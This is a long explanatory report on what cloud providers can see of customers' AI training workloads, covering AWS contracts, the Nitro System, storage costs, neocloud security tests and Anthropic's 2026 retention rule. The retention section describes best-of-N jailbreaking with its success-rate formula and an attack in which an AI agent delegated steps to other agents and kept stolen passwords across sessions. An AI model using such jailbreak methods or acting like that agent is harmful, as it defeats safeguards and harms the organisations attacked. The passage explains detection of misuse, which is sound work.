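# Why Cloud Providers Do Not Normally Collect Customers' Code, Training Data and Hyperparameters, and What Collecting Them Would Cost

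## What a cloud provider can and cannot see of an AI workload

Cloud computing means renting computing hardware over the internet. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centers full of servers, and customers pay to use them by the second, hour or month instead of buying their own. Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and many developers would rather rent these than pay up front for the chips, buildings and power supply. A company that rents out hardware is called a compute provider, and one that sells access to its own AI model is called a model provider. Some companies, including Google, are both.

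A compute provider knows who its customers are and how much hardware each of them uses. It does not normally keep or read their code, training data or hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before training starts, such as the size of the model and the learning rate (how far the model changes at each step). Some proposals for regulating AI depend on this kind of information, for instance whether a developer trained a model on biological data. A government that wants to check it has few sources besides the developer and the compute provider.

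### Training a model on rented machines

The customer first asks for a certain number and type of servers, linked by a fast network, and the provider's scheduling software assigns free machines. Each server holds ordinary processors and several AI accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many simple calculations at once. Providers usually run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and isolated code and data. A customer that trains very large models tends to have whole servers to itself. It can then take them as "bare metal", without the hypervisor, and run all the software on them, though the provider still controls the network.

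Next the customer loads its training code and data and starts the run. The ordinary processors send work to the accelerators, which do the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large matrices. Over weeks or months, the run adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. When the run ends, the customer saves the weights and gives the machines back.

While a customer uses the machines, the provider's software tracks power draw, temperature and the state of the network so that staff can deal with failing machines, and it counts the hours for the bill. For maintenance and billing, the provider needs to know which machines are running and for whom, but not what the customer is training or on what data. Policy researchers call the customer's computing task a workload, and most of what follows depends on the difference between measuring a workload from outside and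 reading what is in it.

### Five kinds of information

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) sorts what a provider could know about a customer into five kinds, from the name on the account to the customer's code.

| Kind | What it contains | Who uses it | Do providers collect it? (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Billing, marketing and fraud teams; authorities with a legal request | Yes |
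| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Billing and capacity planning | Yes |
| Cluster (a group of linked servers) | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Engineers who keep the service running | Yes |
| Node (a single server) | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | Engineers who tune the service; customers | Some do |
| Workload | Code, data, hyperparameters | The customer | No |

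The evidence for these answers is now more than two years old. The researchers interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of six companies. Current documents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) support some rows more strongly than others.

Customer information is the clearest example of what a provider can see. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* distinguish "account information", such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing details, from "customer content", which is whatever the customer stores or processes. AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) applies only to account-type information and expressly excludes content. Heim and colleagues point out that a determined customer can fake much of its account information. Billing records are far harder to falsify, because the provider creates them itself from the machines it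 has assigned.

The 2024 interviews remain the better evidence on cluster and node measurements. According to AWS's documentation, customers can use CloudWatch, its monitoring service, to track the processor use of the machines they rent, but this does not establish how much AWS collects for its own purposes from a customer running thousands of accelerators. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research on measurements from their own clusters, so the practice is at least not rare. But Heim and colleagues judged it unusual to collect the most detailed measurements for an individual customer, such as counts of the operations a chip performs at each level of numerical precision. They also found that providers would have trouble collecting any node-level data from bare-metal machines, and warned that some of these measurements could reveal details of the customer's data without anyone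 opening a file.

They wrote that providers "cannot typically retain or inspect" workload-level information, "by design". This is a fair summary of the industry, but it combines three claims that are not always true together.

### Not keeping, not being allowed to look, not being able to look

A provider that says it cannot see a customer's content might mean that it does not keep the content, that its contract forbids it to look, or that it has no technical means of looking. Each can be true without the others.

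Cloud providers keep whatever their customers store with them, so the claim that they do not keep content is literally false for stored content. Training data that a developer puts on Amazon's storage service is on Amazon's disks. Under the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, the company will ordinarily leave a departing customer's content in place for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it. However, a provider normally has no copy for its own use and no record of what the content was.

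The same agreement bars AWS from accessing or using customer content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or a binding government order. AWS's FAQs rule out access for any purpose without the customer's agreement, which fits the contract only if signing it counts as agreeing. In an overview of its privacy features, AWS prohibits remote access by staff even for maintenance, except at the customer's request, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law. The differences are small, and AWS may well follow the strictest version, but the contract leaves it more room to access content for maintenance than the web pages suggest.

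Whether a cloud provider's staff can see customer data depends on how each service is built. AWS says its staff have no technical means of accessing customer data in several services, including its machine rental service, Amazon EC2. EC2 servers run on the Nitro System, which AWS designed without any way for staff to log in or read customers' memory. For other systems, AWS limits each employee to the access a task requires, logs what employees do, and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. These controls make unauthorized access difficult and likely to leave a trace, but they don't make it technically impossible. Customers can further restrict access by encrypting stored data with keys they control.

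AWS sometimes fails to distinguish the three. *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data* says AWS has no "visibility into, or knowledge of" the content of a customer's account. For memory on an EC2 machine, this follows from how Amazon built the server. Across all AWS services, the claim is better read as a statement of policy and habit.

A regulator would meet a different obstacle in each case. A legal order overrides a provider's promise not to look, and the AWS contract already allows for such orders. AWS says it would try to redirect the authorities to the customer, object to an order it thought too broad, and notify the customer where the law allows. If the provider has kept no data from last year's training run, an order cannot obtain it, although a new law could require the provider to start keeping records. If staff have no technical means of access, they cannot comply with an order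 to look unless the provider redesigns the system or the customer cooperates.

### Rented machines and managed services

Whether hyperparameters reach the provider depends on which product the customer buys. They do not when the customer only rents a machine. AWS tells EC2 customers that they are responsible for configuring the operating system and the software they install. AWS receives the request for machines, but the learning rate sits in a script or settings file inside the customer's virtual machine, and the customer does not have to disclose it to rent the machine.

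Amazon SageMaker, by contrast, is a managed service. The customer describes a training job, and AWS sets up the machines, runs the job and saves the resulting model. The customer sends the description as a structured request, and AWS's *CreateTrainingJob* lists its fields. One field identifies the container image, a package that holds the training code. Others give the location of the data, the type and number of machines, and the maximum running time. Another holds up to 100 hyperparameters as name-value pairs. The customer has to grant SageMaker permission to read the data and download the code, because the service itself feeds the data into the container. AWS's software therefore handles the code, training data and hyperparameters, but this does not mean that AWS employees read them.

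SageMaker stores the hyperparameters of training jobs. AWS's documentation gives the example of searching past jobs for those with a learning rate below 0.5, which requires the service to have kept the values. AWS also records requests to SageMaker, along with their parameters, in a logging service called CloudTrail, where customers can view the past 90 days by default. It is unclear whether hyperparameter values appear in these logs in full, because the sample entries AWS publishes cover setting up a finished model and none covers a training job.

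The contract's promise about content may not cover these stored values. AWS counts software, data and computational results as content, and excludes tags, permissions and "similar items related to the management of AWS resources". Hyperparameters do not clearly belong to either group, because they are part of what the customer is computing but are sent in the same form as the machine count. AWS warns customers against putting passwords or other secrets in the hyperparameter field and holds them responsible for any resulting exposure. A question on AWS's support forum, *Clarification on free-form text fields in AWS Bedrock User Guide*, quotes a related warning that text in tags and name fields may be used for billing or diagnostic logs. That warning does not settle whether hyperparameters count as content either, because a hyperparameter field is not a name field.

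SageMaker also collects a little information about customers' code. According to AWS's *Data Privacy in Amazon SageMaker AI*, this is aggregate data on the software libraries that customers use in training, such as those for spreading a job over many machines, and on crashes and other errors. Customers can opt out, and collection is off by default for jobs they create in the web console.

Google sells a comparable service, formerly named Vertex AI. Its customers must also provide a Python program or a container image before a job can start, according to Google Cloud's *Create a serverless training job*.

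The "no" in the last row of the table therefore holds for rented machines, but not always for managed services. On a managed service, the provider receives and keeps hyperparameters if the customer fills in the field. The field is optional, and a developer that prefers privacy can write the values into the container and leave the field blank. This exception probably matters less for AI governance than it first appears, because the workloads that most concern Heim and colleagues are very large and run on dedicated machines, where the developer's own engineers can control the software.

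### Why AI governance raises the question

Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Providers would secure models against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers report about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers' existing records contain much of what they would need for record-keeping and some of what they would need for verification.

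They go furthest on the size of a training run. Providers bill by chip-hours, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of calculations. The estimate is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of use × share of the peak actually achieved

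President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak. That estimate looks high. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 60,000 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough. By either estimate, few customers rent that many chips, and a provider can identify them from its billing records without looking at their content.

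But the product is only an upper limit. A customer with 60,000 chips might train one large model, train ten small ones or spend the quarter answering users' questions with a model it already has, and the bill would be the same. Cluster and node measurements can help the provider tell these uses apart. The provider cannot determine from the measurements or the bill which data went into the model or which tests the developer ran on it. The 2023 order called for developers to report both whether they had used biological sequence data and how their models had done in safety tests, but it specified no way to check the answers.

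To check some details of an AI workload, a provider would at present have to read the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues favor a larger role for providers but call that level of access unacceptable. They hope that confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing, might let a customer prove a single fact about a workload without revealing anything else. In 2024 they considered such proofs possible in principle, but nobody had fully validated them in commercial use.

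## Amazon's Nitro System: servers built so that staff cannot read customer memory

Amazon's EC2 servers run on the Nitro System, which replaced the software that administrators had used to manage rented machines. Amazon completed the replacement in 2017, and according to AWS (2024), every type of EC2 machine launched since the start of 2018 uses Nitro.

Keeping staff out of customers' memory matters because the data there is usually unencrypted. A customer can encrypt files on a disk and traffic on a network, but processors normally need readable data to calculate with. During a training run, the code, the current batch of training data, the hyperparameters and the model's weights pass through memory in readable form. Someone who can copy the memory can get them without the customer's passwords or files.

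### How an administrator reaches memory on an ordinary server

AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that a customer's program on a shared server runs directly on the physical processor most of the time, without involving the hypervisor in operations such as adding two numbers. If the program attempts something that could affect the rest of the server, such as changing the processor's control settings, the processor transfers control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor works out a permitted result and returns it, and the program continues as if it had performed the operation itself.

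A virtual machine also needs a disk and a network connection, which the hypervisor does not supply by itself. Programs called device models give each virtual machine imitation devices and pass its requests on to the real ones. These programs need a complete operating system, which commonly runs in its own privileged virtual machine. In Xen, the hypervisor behind early EC2 servers, this machine is called dom0, and Amazon's ran Linux.

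An administrator can reach customer memory through dom0. The administrator logs in as on any Linux machine, perhaps to install an update or investigate a fault. Dom0 controls the other virtual machines because its software has to create them, pause them and sometimes move them to other hardware. Moving a running machine requires copying its memory, so dom0 already has the tools to do that. An administrator with full privileges can use them to save a customer's memory to a file and read it. The system permits this, though company rules may forbid it and logs may record it. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori writes that typical commercial hypervisors "provide administrators with full access to the system". Liguori is a senior Amazon engineer and was promoting Nitro, but the description is fair.

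### What Amazon took out

Over several years, Amazon moved all of dom0's jobs onto separate hardware. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the C5 machines of 2017 were the first to run without dom0. Their servers contain several cards, each essentially a small computer with its own processor and software. One card handles the network, and newer versions of it encrypt traffic between EC2 machines. Other cards connect the server to its local and remote disks and can encrypt data on the way. AWS says the encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, so the main processor, which runs the customer's software, never holds them.

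A card called the Nitro Controller manages the server, and Amazon's central systems can send the server instructions only through this card. A security chip extends the Controller's reach to the main circuit board and blocks attempts to overwrite the board's permanent firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. This matters most for bare-metal rentals, where a customer has full control of the main processor and could otherwise leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

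Amazon kept a hypervisor on its shared machines but removed most of what hypervisors usually contain. The Nitro hypervisor starts and stops virtual machines on command from the Controller, divides the memory and processor cores among them, and connects each one to the cards. It has no networking software, general file system or remote login service, and no command line where an administrator could type commands.

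Staff still maintain the servers, but only through a fixed set of commands, none of which returns customer data. The system checks who is giving each command and whether that person is allowed to give it, then logs it. In dom0 an administrator could run any program, including one that copies memory, but on a Nitro server even the most senior administrator can run only these commands.

Amazon can still measure how customers use Nitro hardware. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller never starts a connection to Amazon's management network. Amazon's central systems regularly poll it for usage metrics and command logs. The system treats an unexpected outgoing connection as a sign of a fault or an intrusion and alerts staff. Amazon therefore has a narrow, predefined route for collecting telemetry but none for collecting the contents of memory.

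AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon as saying that its employees also have no mechanism for accessing the data customers send to GPUs or to Trainium and Inferentia, the AI chips Amazon designs itself. AI workloads do most of their work on these accelerators, so protecting only the ordinary processors would be of limited use.

The design makes some faults harder to diagnose. When a subtle fault occasionally appears on a production server, staff cannot log in to examine it, so they have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS concedes that this is less convenient but considers the trade-off worthwhile.

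### The promise in the contract and the review by NCC Group

Amazon's service terms have included this claim since 2023. AWS states that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content on AWS Nitro System EC2 instances", and that they have no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify it. The clause also covers encrypted remote disks attached to these servers. Unlike the general customer agreement, it has no exception for maintenance or legal orders, presumably because it describes what staff can do, not only what Amazon allows them to do. However, it does not cover unencrypted disks, which customers can still choose, or Amazon's other services.

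Amazon also commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven claims about Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded in the German edition of the consultancy's report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, that the architecture fully supported all seven. Four of the claims are that staff cannot log in to a server, reach customer content through the maintenance commands, read content on local or encrypted remote disks, or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every maintenance command requires authorization, that the system logs every command, and that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

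The review also described what a malicious administrator could still do. Before giving a command, an administrator must obtain a digital token that covers particular machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines any one misuse could affect, and no emergency procedure exists for switching the protections off. Redford and Kuan compared the worst effect of such an attack to a minor hardware failure. A rogue administrator might therefore interrupt a customer's training run but could not read its data.

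Redford and Kuan based their conclusions about Nitro's design on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on internal documents they read on an Amazon computer. They did no practical testing and did not examine in detail how Amazon had built the components. The hypervisor, the cards and their software, and the physical security of the data centers were outside the scope of the review. Redford and Kuan expressly declined to vouch that Amazon's information was accurate or that the servers in use matched the design. So if Amazon built what it described, its administrators cannot read customer memory. AWS (2026) goes further in conference slides, saying the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". In the same slides, AWS advertises a 2026 white paper on a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and refers to "mathematical proof of correctness".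 Such a proof could give some assurance that the implementation matches the design, at least for the software it covers.

Even a perfect implementation would leave another gap, because the claims cover employees acting alone or in small groups, not Amazon acting as a company. Amazon writes and signs the software on the cards and in the hypervisor, and it can update both while customers' machines keep running. Its review and signing process exists to stop a rogue engineer, and would not stop a command that reads memory from being added if management had approved it. Bare-metal machines would probably be harder to alter in this way, because they have no hypervisor.

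Amazon might therefore be able to carry out a government order for workload-level information by changing only its software. Customers have to trust that Amazon has not made such a change and will not. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can replace some of that trust with evidence.

### Customer-held keys and the customer's share of the work

Nitro protects data in use. Encryption is the main protection for stored data, and its effectiveness depends on who controls the key. According to AWS, all its services support encryption, and most let customers manage their own keys. Customers can keep the keys in Amazon's key management service, which runs on hardware that Amazon says its staff cannot read. They can also keep them outside Amazon's data centers with External Key Store, which AWS (2023) aimed at customers with a regulatory need to do so.

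Encryption systems of this kind normally encrypt the data on a disk with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key. To use the disk, a server sends the encrypted key to whoever holds the master key and gets back a usable copy. A customer that holds the master key on its own premises can refuse to decrypt it. If the customer cuts the connection, neither Amazon nor an authority that orders Amazon to hand over the data can read it.

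A customer that holds the master key controls access to its archived data, but it cannot refuse to decrypt that data while training a model, because the training code has to read it. The key does not protect the contents of memory during the run, so their protection depends on Nitro.

Neither protection helps if the customer is careless. A thief who logs in with a developer's password gets the same access as the developer, even on Nitro. Amazon therefore divides security duties with its customers, which the industry calls shared responsibility. In the customer agreement, AWS undertakes to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. Customers are responsible for configuring the services properly, protecting their accounts and making backups. Amazon also disclaims responsibility for unauthorized access to a customer's account, unless its own breach of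 the agreement caused it. The division of duties depends on the product. When Amazon installs its servers in a customer's own building, for example, the customer also takes over physical security.

The service terms also let Amazon learn about a workload without technical access. Customers must provide information about their content, including copies of some software, when Amazon reasonably requests it to check that they are following the agreement. Amazon could use this clause to ask a developer what it is training and on what data, but would have little means of checking the answer if the training ran on an EC2 machine.

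### Why a provider would give up access

Amazon says it built Nitro to keep staff from reading customer memory because customers worry about putting sensitive data in the cloud. Liguori writes that the company foresaw operational difficulties and accepted them for the customers' sake. But All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) lists better performance and price ahead of security among Nitro's benefits. Moving management work onto the cards also leaves more of the main processor for customers to rent. Given these benefits, Amazon might well have built the cards even if it had not considered privacy.

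Amazon could have given its administrators a login to the new hardware without losing the performance gains, and repairs would have been easier, so speed does not explain why there is no login. Several other reasons are plausible, and most of them also apply to other providers and to collecting workload-level information in general.

One is the risk from insiders. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk, and they might be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. Redford and Kuan observe that in many organizations a few administrators end up with full access to nearly everything, and they add that AWS staff have no business reason for such access to customers' data. Insider risk seems to me the best explanation of why Amazon removed the login, but it explains less about collection by software,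 because a program can inspect memory without an employee reading any of it, as Google's scanner for cryptocurrency mining does.

Another reason not to collect customers' code and data is that the provider's copies could be stolen. Developers already keep this material on Amazon's disks, where their own keys can protect it. But to check workloads, a provider would need copies it could read, which those keys would no longer protect. It would also be gathering the trade secrets of many rival developers in one place. Amazon's standard agreement limits the damages it would owe after a breach. Neither side is liable for lost profits or the value of the customer's content, and with few exceptions total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Amazon would probably lose more from customers leaving. Customers' reaction to Anthropic's 30-day retention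 rule in 2026 is better evidence of how much they care than anything in Amazon's documents.

The legal argument against collection is stronger for training data than for code or hyperparameters, because text collected from the web almost always contains personal data, while training code rarely does and a learning rate does not. European data protection law distinguishes a processor, which handles personal data on a customer's instructions, from a controller, which decides what the data is for. Amazon's terms mostly treat it as a processor and leave customers to write the privacy notices and obtain any consent. If Amazon kept copies of training data for its own checks, it would probably become a controller of those copies and have to justify holding them. A law requiring providers to keep the data could provide that justification. Holding information also leads to court orders, but Amazon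 has limited the expense by requiring customers to reimburse it for staff time and lawyers' fees when it has to answer subpoenas in certain disputes about their use of its services.

Customers have a particular reason to object when their provider is also a rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models and rent hardware to companies that compete with those models. Knowing a competitor's hyperparameters and choice of training data could save them months of experiments. Amazon promises in its service terms not to use customers' content to compete with them. The promise also covers usage data that Amazon can link to a particular account, which is sensible because even the number of chips a rival has rented is commercially useful. But rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, providers without models of their own would probably collect workload-level information freely, and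 Heim and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews with large and small companies.

Amazon keeps some customer content when it has a use for it. Its service terms allow it to store content that customers process with certain security and monitoring products, and to use that content to improve them. For GuardDuty, which looks for signs of an attack, the terms cover files that it identifies as malicious and whatever its runtime monitoring feature processes. Amazon may keep this material unless the customer opts out. These exceptions suggest that Amazon does not object in principle to holding customer content, but it has little to gain and a good deal to lose from keeping a copy of an ordinary training run.

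### What storage would cost

Expense is the easiest explanation to test. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that let them resume after a failure. A full checkpoint includes the weights and several other numbers that the training algorithm tracks for each weight, commonly around 15 bytes per parameter in total. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore about 15 terabytes. Saving 1,000 of them during a 90-day run, or roughly one every two hours, produces 15 petabytes.

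Suppose that storage costs 21 dollars per terabyte a month, close to what Amazon has charged large customers for standard storage in recent years. Then:

15,000 terabytes × $21 = $315,000 a month

For comparison, the earlier example of a 10^26-operation run uses 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 82 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about 164 million dollars, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Storing every checkpoint for a month would add 0.2 percent to that cost, and storing them all for a year would add 2.3 percent. If the price of storage doubled, a year of storage would still add less than 5 percent.

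Checkpoints are also much larger than most of what a regulator would want. The table applies the same prices to other material from the same run. Its figures are based on 15 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word) at about four bytes each, and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

| What the provider keeps | Size | Cost per month | Share of the $164 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
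| Code and hyperparameters | Under 1 gigabyte | About 2 cents | Negligible |
| Training text | 60 terabytes | $1,260 | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 15 petabytes | $315,000 | 0.2% |
| Hourly copies of all accelerator memory | 6.6 million terabytes | $138 million | 84% |

Storage is prohibitively expensive only in the last row, where the provider records everything. Video would cost more to store than text, and the provider would also have to pay to secure the archive and to have people interpret it, which could easily cost more than the disks. But storing a customer's code and hyperparameters would cost only two cents a month, so the price of storage does not explain why a provider declines to keep them.

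### Tests of 25 AI cloud companies

Few companies that rent out AI chips have Amazon's resources. Many are "neoclouds", newer firms that specialize in AI hardware, and their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these providers, tested 32 clusters from 25 AI cloud companies between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reported that some of them failed to isolate customers from one another.

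The mildest failures exposed information about other customers, such as the names of their machines. At one provider, the testers could retrieve logs and measurements for every customer, among them banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data included how busy each customer's chips were, how much storage each directory used and the names of customers' projects. A competitor could learn a fair amount from such records, which providers normally treat as harmless telemetry.

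Some failures also exposed customers' data. In the most serious case, one customer could run commands in another's environment, which the testers demonstrated with a second account of their own. That provider's hardware also hosted a company selling public access to AI models, so that company's users' prompts were at risk too. All the affected providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let SemiAnalysis verify the repairs.

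Most of these findings are about what one customer could see of another, but a few are about what staff could see, which is the subject of Nitro's best-known promise. At one provider, a single company key gave full privileges on every machine in the cluster. Nanos and colleagues also list controls that let employees obtain privileged access to customers' logs without permission as a common design flaw. At companies like these, a customer's privacy depends on staff choosing not to look, and a government order to inspect a workload would be technically much easier to carry out than at Amazon. According to Nanos and colleagues, the largest AI developers already guard against this by renting bare-metal clusters and restricting what the provider's operators can do.

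## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and OpenAI's alternative, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are model providers. Their customers send prompts to a finished model and get answers back, so these companies keep or delete conversations, not the code, training data and hyperparameters that a developer uses on rented machines. Their 2026 disagreement over retention is still useful evidence about compute providers. For safety reasons, Anthropic began keeping content that it had previously agreed not to keep for many businesses. The businesses' objections, and the systems both companies then built, give some idea of what might happen if a compute provider began keeping workload-level information.

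### The rule that came with Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps every prompt and answer from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. It then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires keeping them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum and lists six models under the rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9.

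The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, under which a provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. A business that wanted Fable 5 had to switch retention on, but one that refused could keep using older models with zero data retention. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

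InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the rule at first also required customers of Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to many companies' models, to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up the main reason for buying models through Bedrock. Customers had three days to try the arrangement before Anthropic, citing a US export control directive, asked AWS on June 12 to withdraw both models for all users.

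The models later returned on different terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores the conversations itself and does not share them with Anthropic. Customers must agree to let AWS review them because Anthropic requires human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this review covers only traffic flagged by an automated classifier. Bedrock rejects requests to Fable 5 from accounts set to zero retention.

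AWS, a compute provider, has therefore begun to store some customers' prompts for safety purposes, and its staff may read some of them. It does this as a seller of model access, which doesn't affect its promises about the memory of EC2 machines. But this shows that a large cloud company will keep and inspect content if a supplier insists and the customer consents.

### Why Anthropic wanted a history of requests

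Under zero retention, a safety system checks each request separately and then discards it. Anthropic argues that some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together, sometimes from several accounts.

One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each version has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is:

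1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the safeguards stop 99.5 percent of attempts, so p is 0.005. After 500 attempts, the attacker has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Five hundred near-identical requests from the same account would look very alarming, even though any one of them alone would not.

Other attacks consist of steps that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security professionals ask such questions every day, so neither conversation is worth acting on by itself.

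An account's history can be much stronger evidence of an attacker than a single question. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers ask a certain kind of question three times as often as other users do. One such question raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker to about 3 in 10,000, which is far too low to justify suspending anyone. Ten such questions, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and bring them to roughly six to one. Real questions are not independent, because a security researcher who asks one will probably ask more, so the true odds would be lower, but still much higher than after a single question.

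This calculation requires the provider to keep some record, though not necessarily the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains some trace of earlier activity. The trace could be a running score for each account, or a count of refused requests, which would be enough to catch the crudest best-of-N attacks.

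Text is more useful than a score. A system needs the words, or a detailed summary of them, to tell whether two questions concern the same target. If investigators discover a new method of attack, they can search last month's conversations for it, whereas a score calculated by the old criteria would be of little help. Somebody also has to separate attackers from security researchers, which is hard without reading what they wrote.

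There is also some evidence that such attacks happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a September threat report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. This supports looking across sessions, but it is weaker support for a 30-day window in particular. None of the reasons Anthropic gives for its rule explains why it chose 30 days instead of seven.

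### Objections from banks, hospitals and law firms

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, explained why many regulated businesses found retention difficult. When a bank lets another company hold its data, it has to notify its own customers, revise contracts and check how the company stores and audits the data. Some rules also restrict who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug safety reports. A law firm might break such a rule by letting an Anthropic reviewer read a client's file, even if the reviewer told nobody.

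US health privacy law requires hospitals to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with an outside company that handles patients' data on their behalf. InfoQ quotes a commenter whose organization had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and who therefore could not let AWS pass the data on. More paperwork can solve part of this problem. Anthropic now lists configurations in which customers with these agreements can use the covered models, and OpenAI accepts health data under some of its own retention arrangements.

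Another commenter called the rule a deal breaker for many German and other European companies. A few anonymous comments do not establish how common these objections were, but Anthropic's response suggests that more than a few customers objected. It developed a replacement with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. It is not known how many customers refused to buy Fable 5.

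An anonymous article, *Zero, with an asterisk*, reports that the day after the launch, Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work. This would be notable because Microsoft resells the model, but the article alone is weak evidence, and Microsoft may have had reasons besides retention.

Some of the anger was about the lack of notice. The same article describes the rule as a disclosure buried in a 319-page safety document. According to InfoQ, AWS introduced the new data-sharing setting in the same minute as the models, without warning customers' security teams. A compute provider could avoid that complaint by announcing a change months ahead, but it would be harder to avoid the objection that an outsider would be holding, and perhaps reading, confidential material.

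### How a court can extend 30 days

A court can order a company to keep data that it promised to delete after 30 days. OpenAI's customers learned this in 2025 through a lawsuit to which they were not parties.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for passages from their articles, and they complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

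The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now it had to keep them indefinitely. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI kept no logs of their prompts and answers, and the order required it only to preserve existing logs.

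OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to hold the conversations it had already set aside and keep preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it came from chats OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business before the preservation order.

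A law firm considering Fable 5 therefore had reason to worry even if it trusted Anthropic. Once Anthropic stores a month of the firm's prompts, a judge in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the firm can order Anthropic to keep them longer, and perhaps to hand some over.

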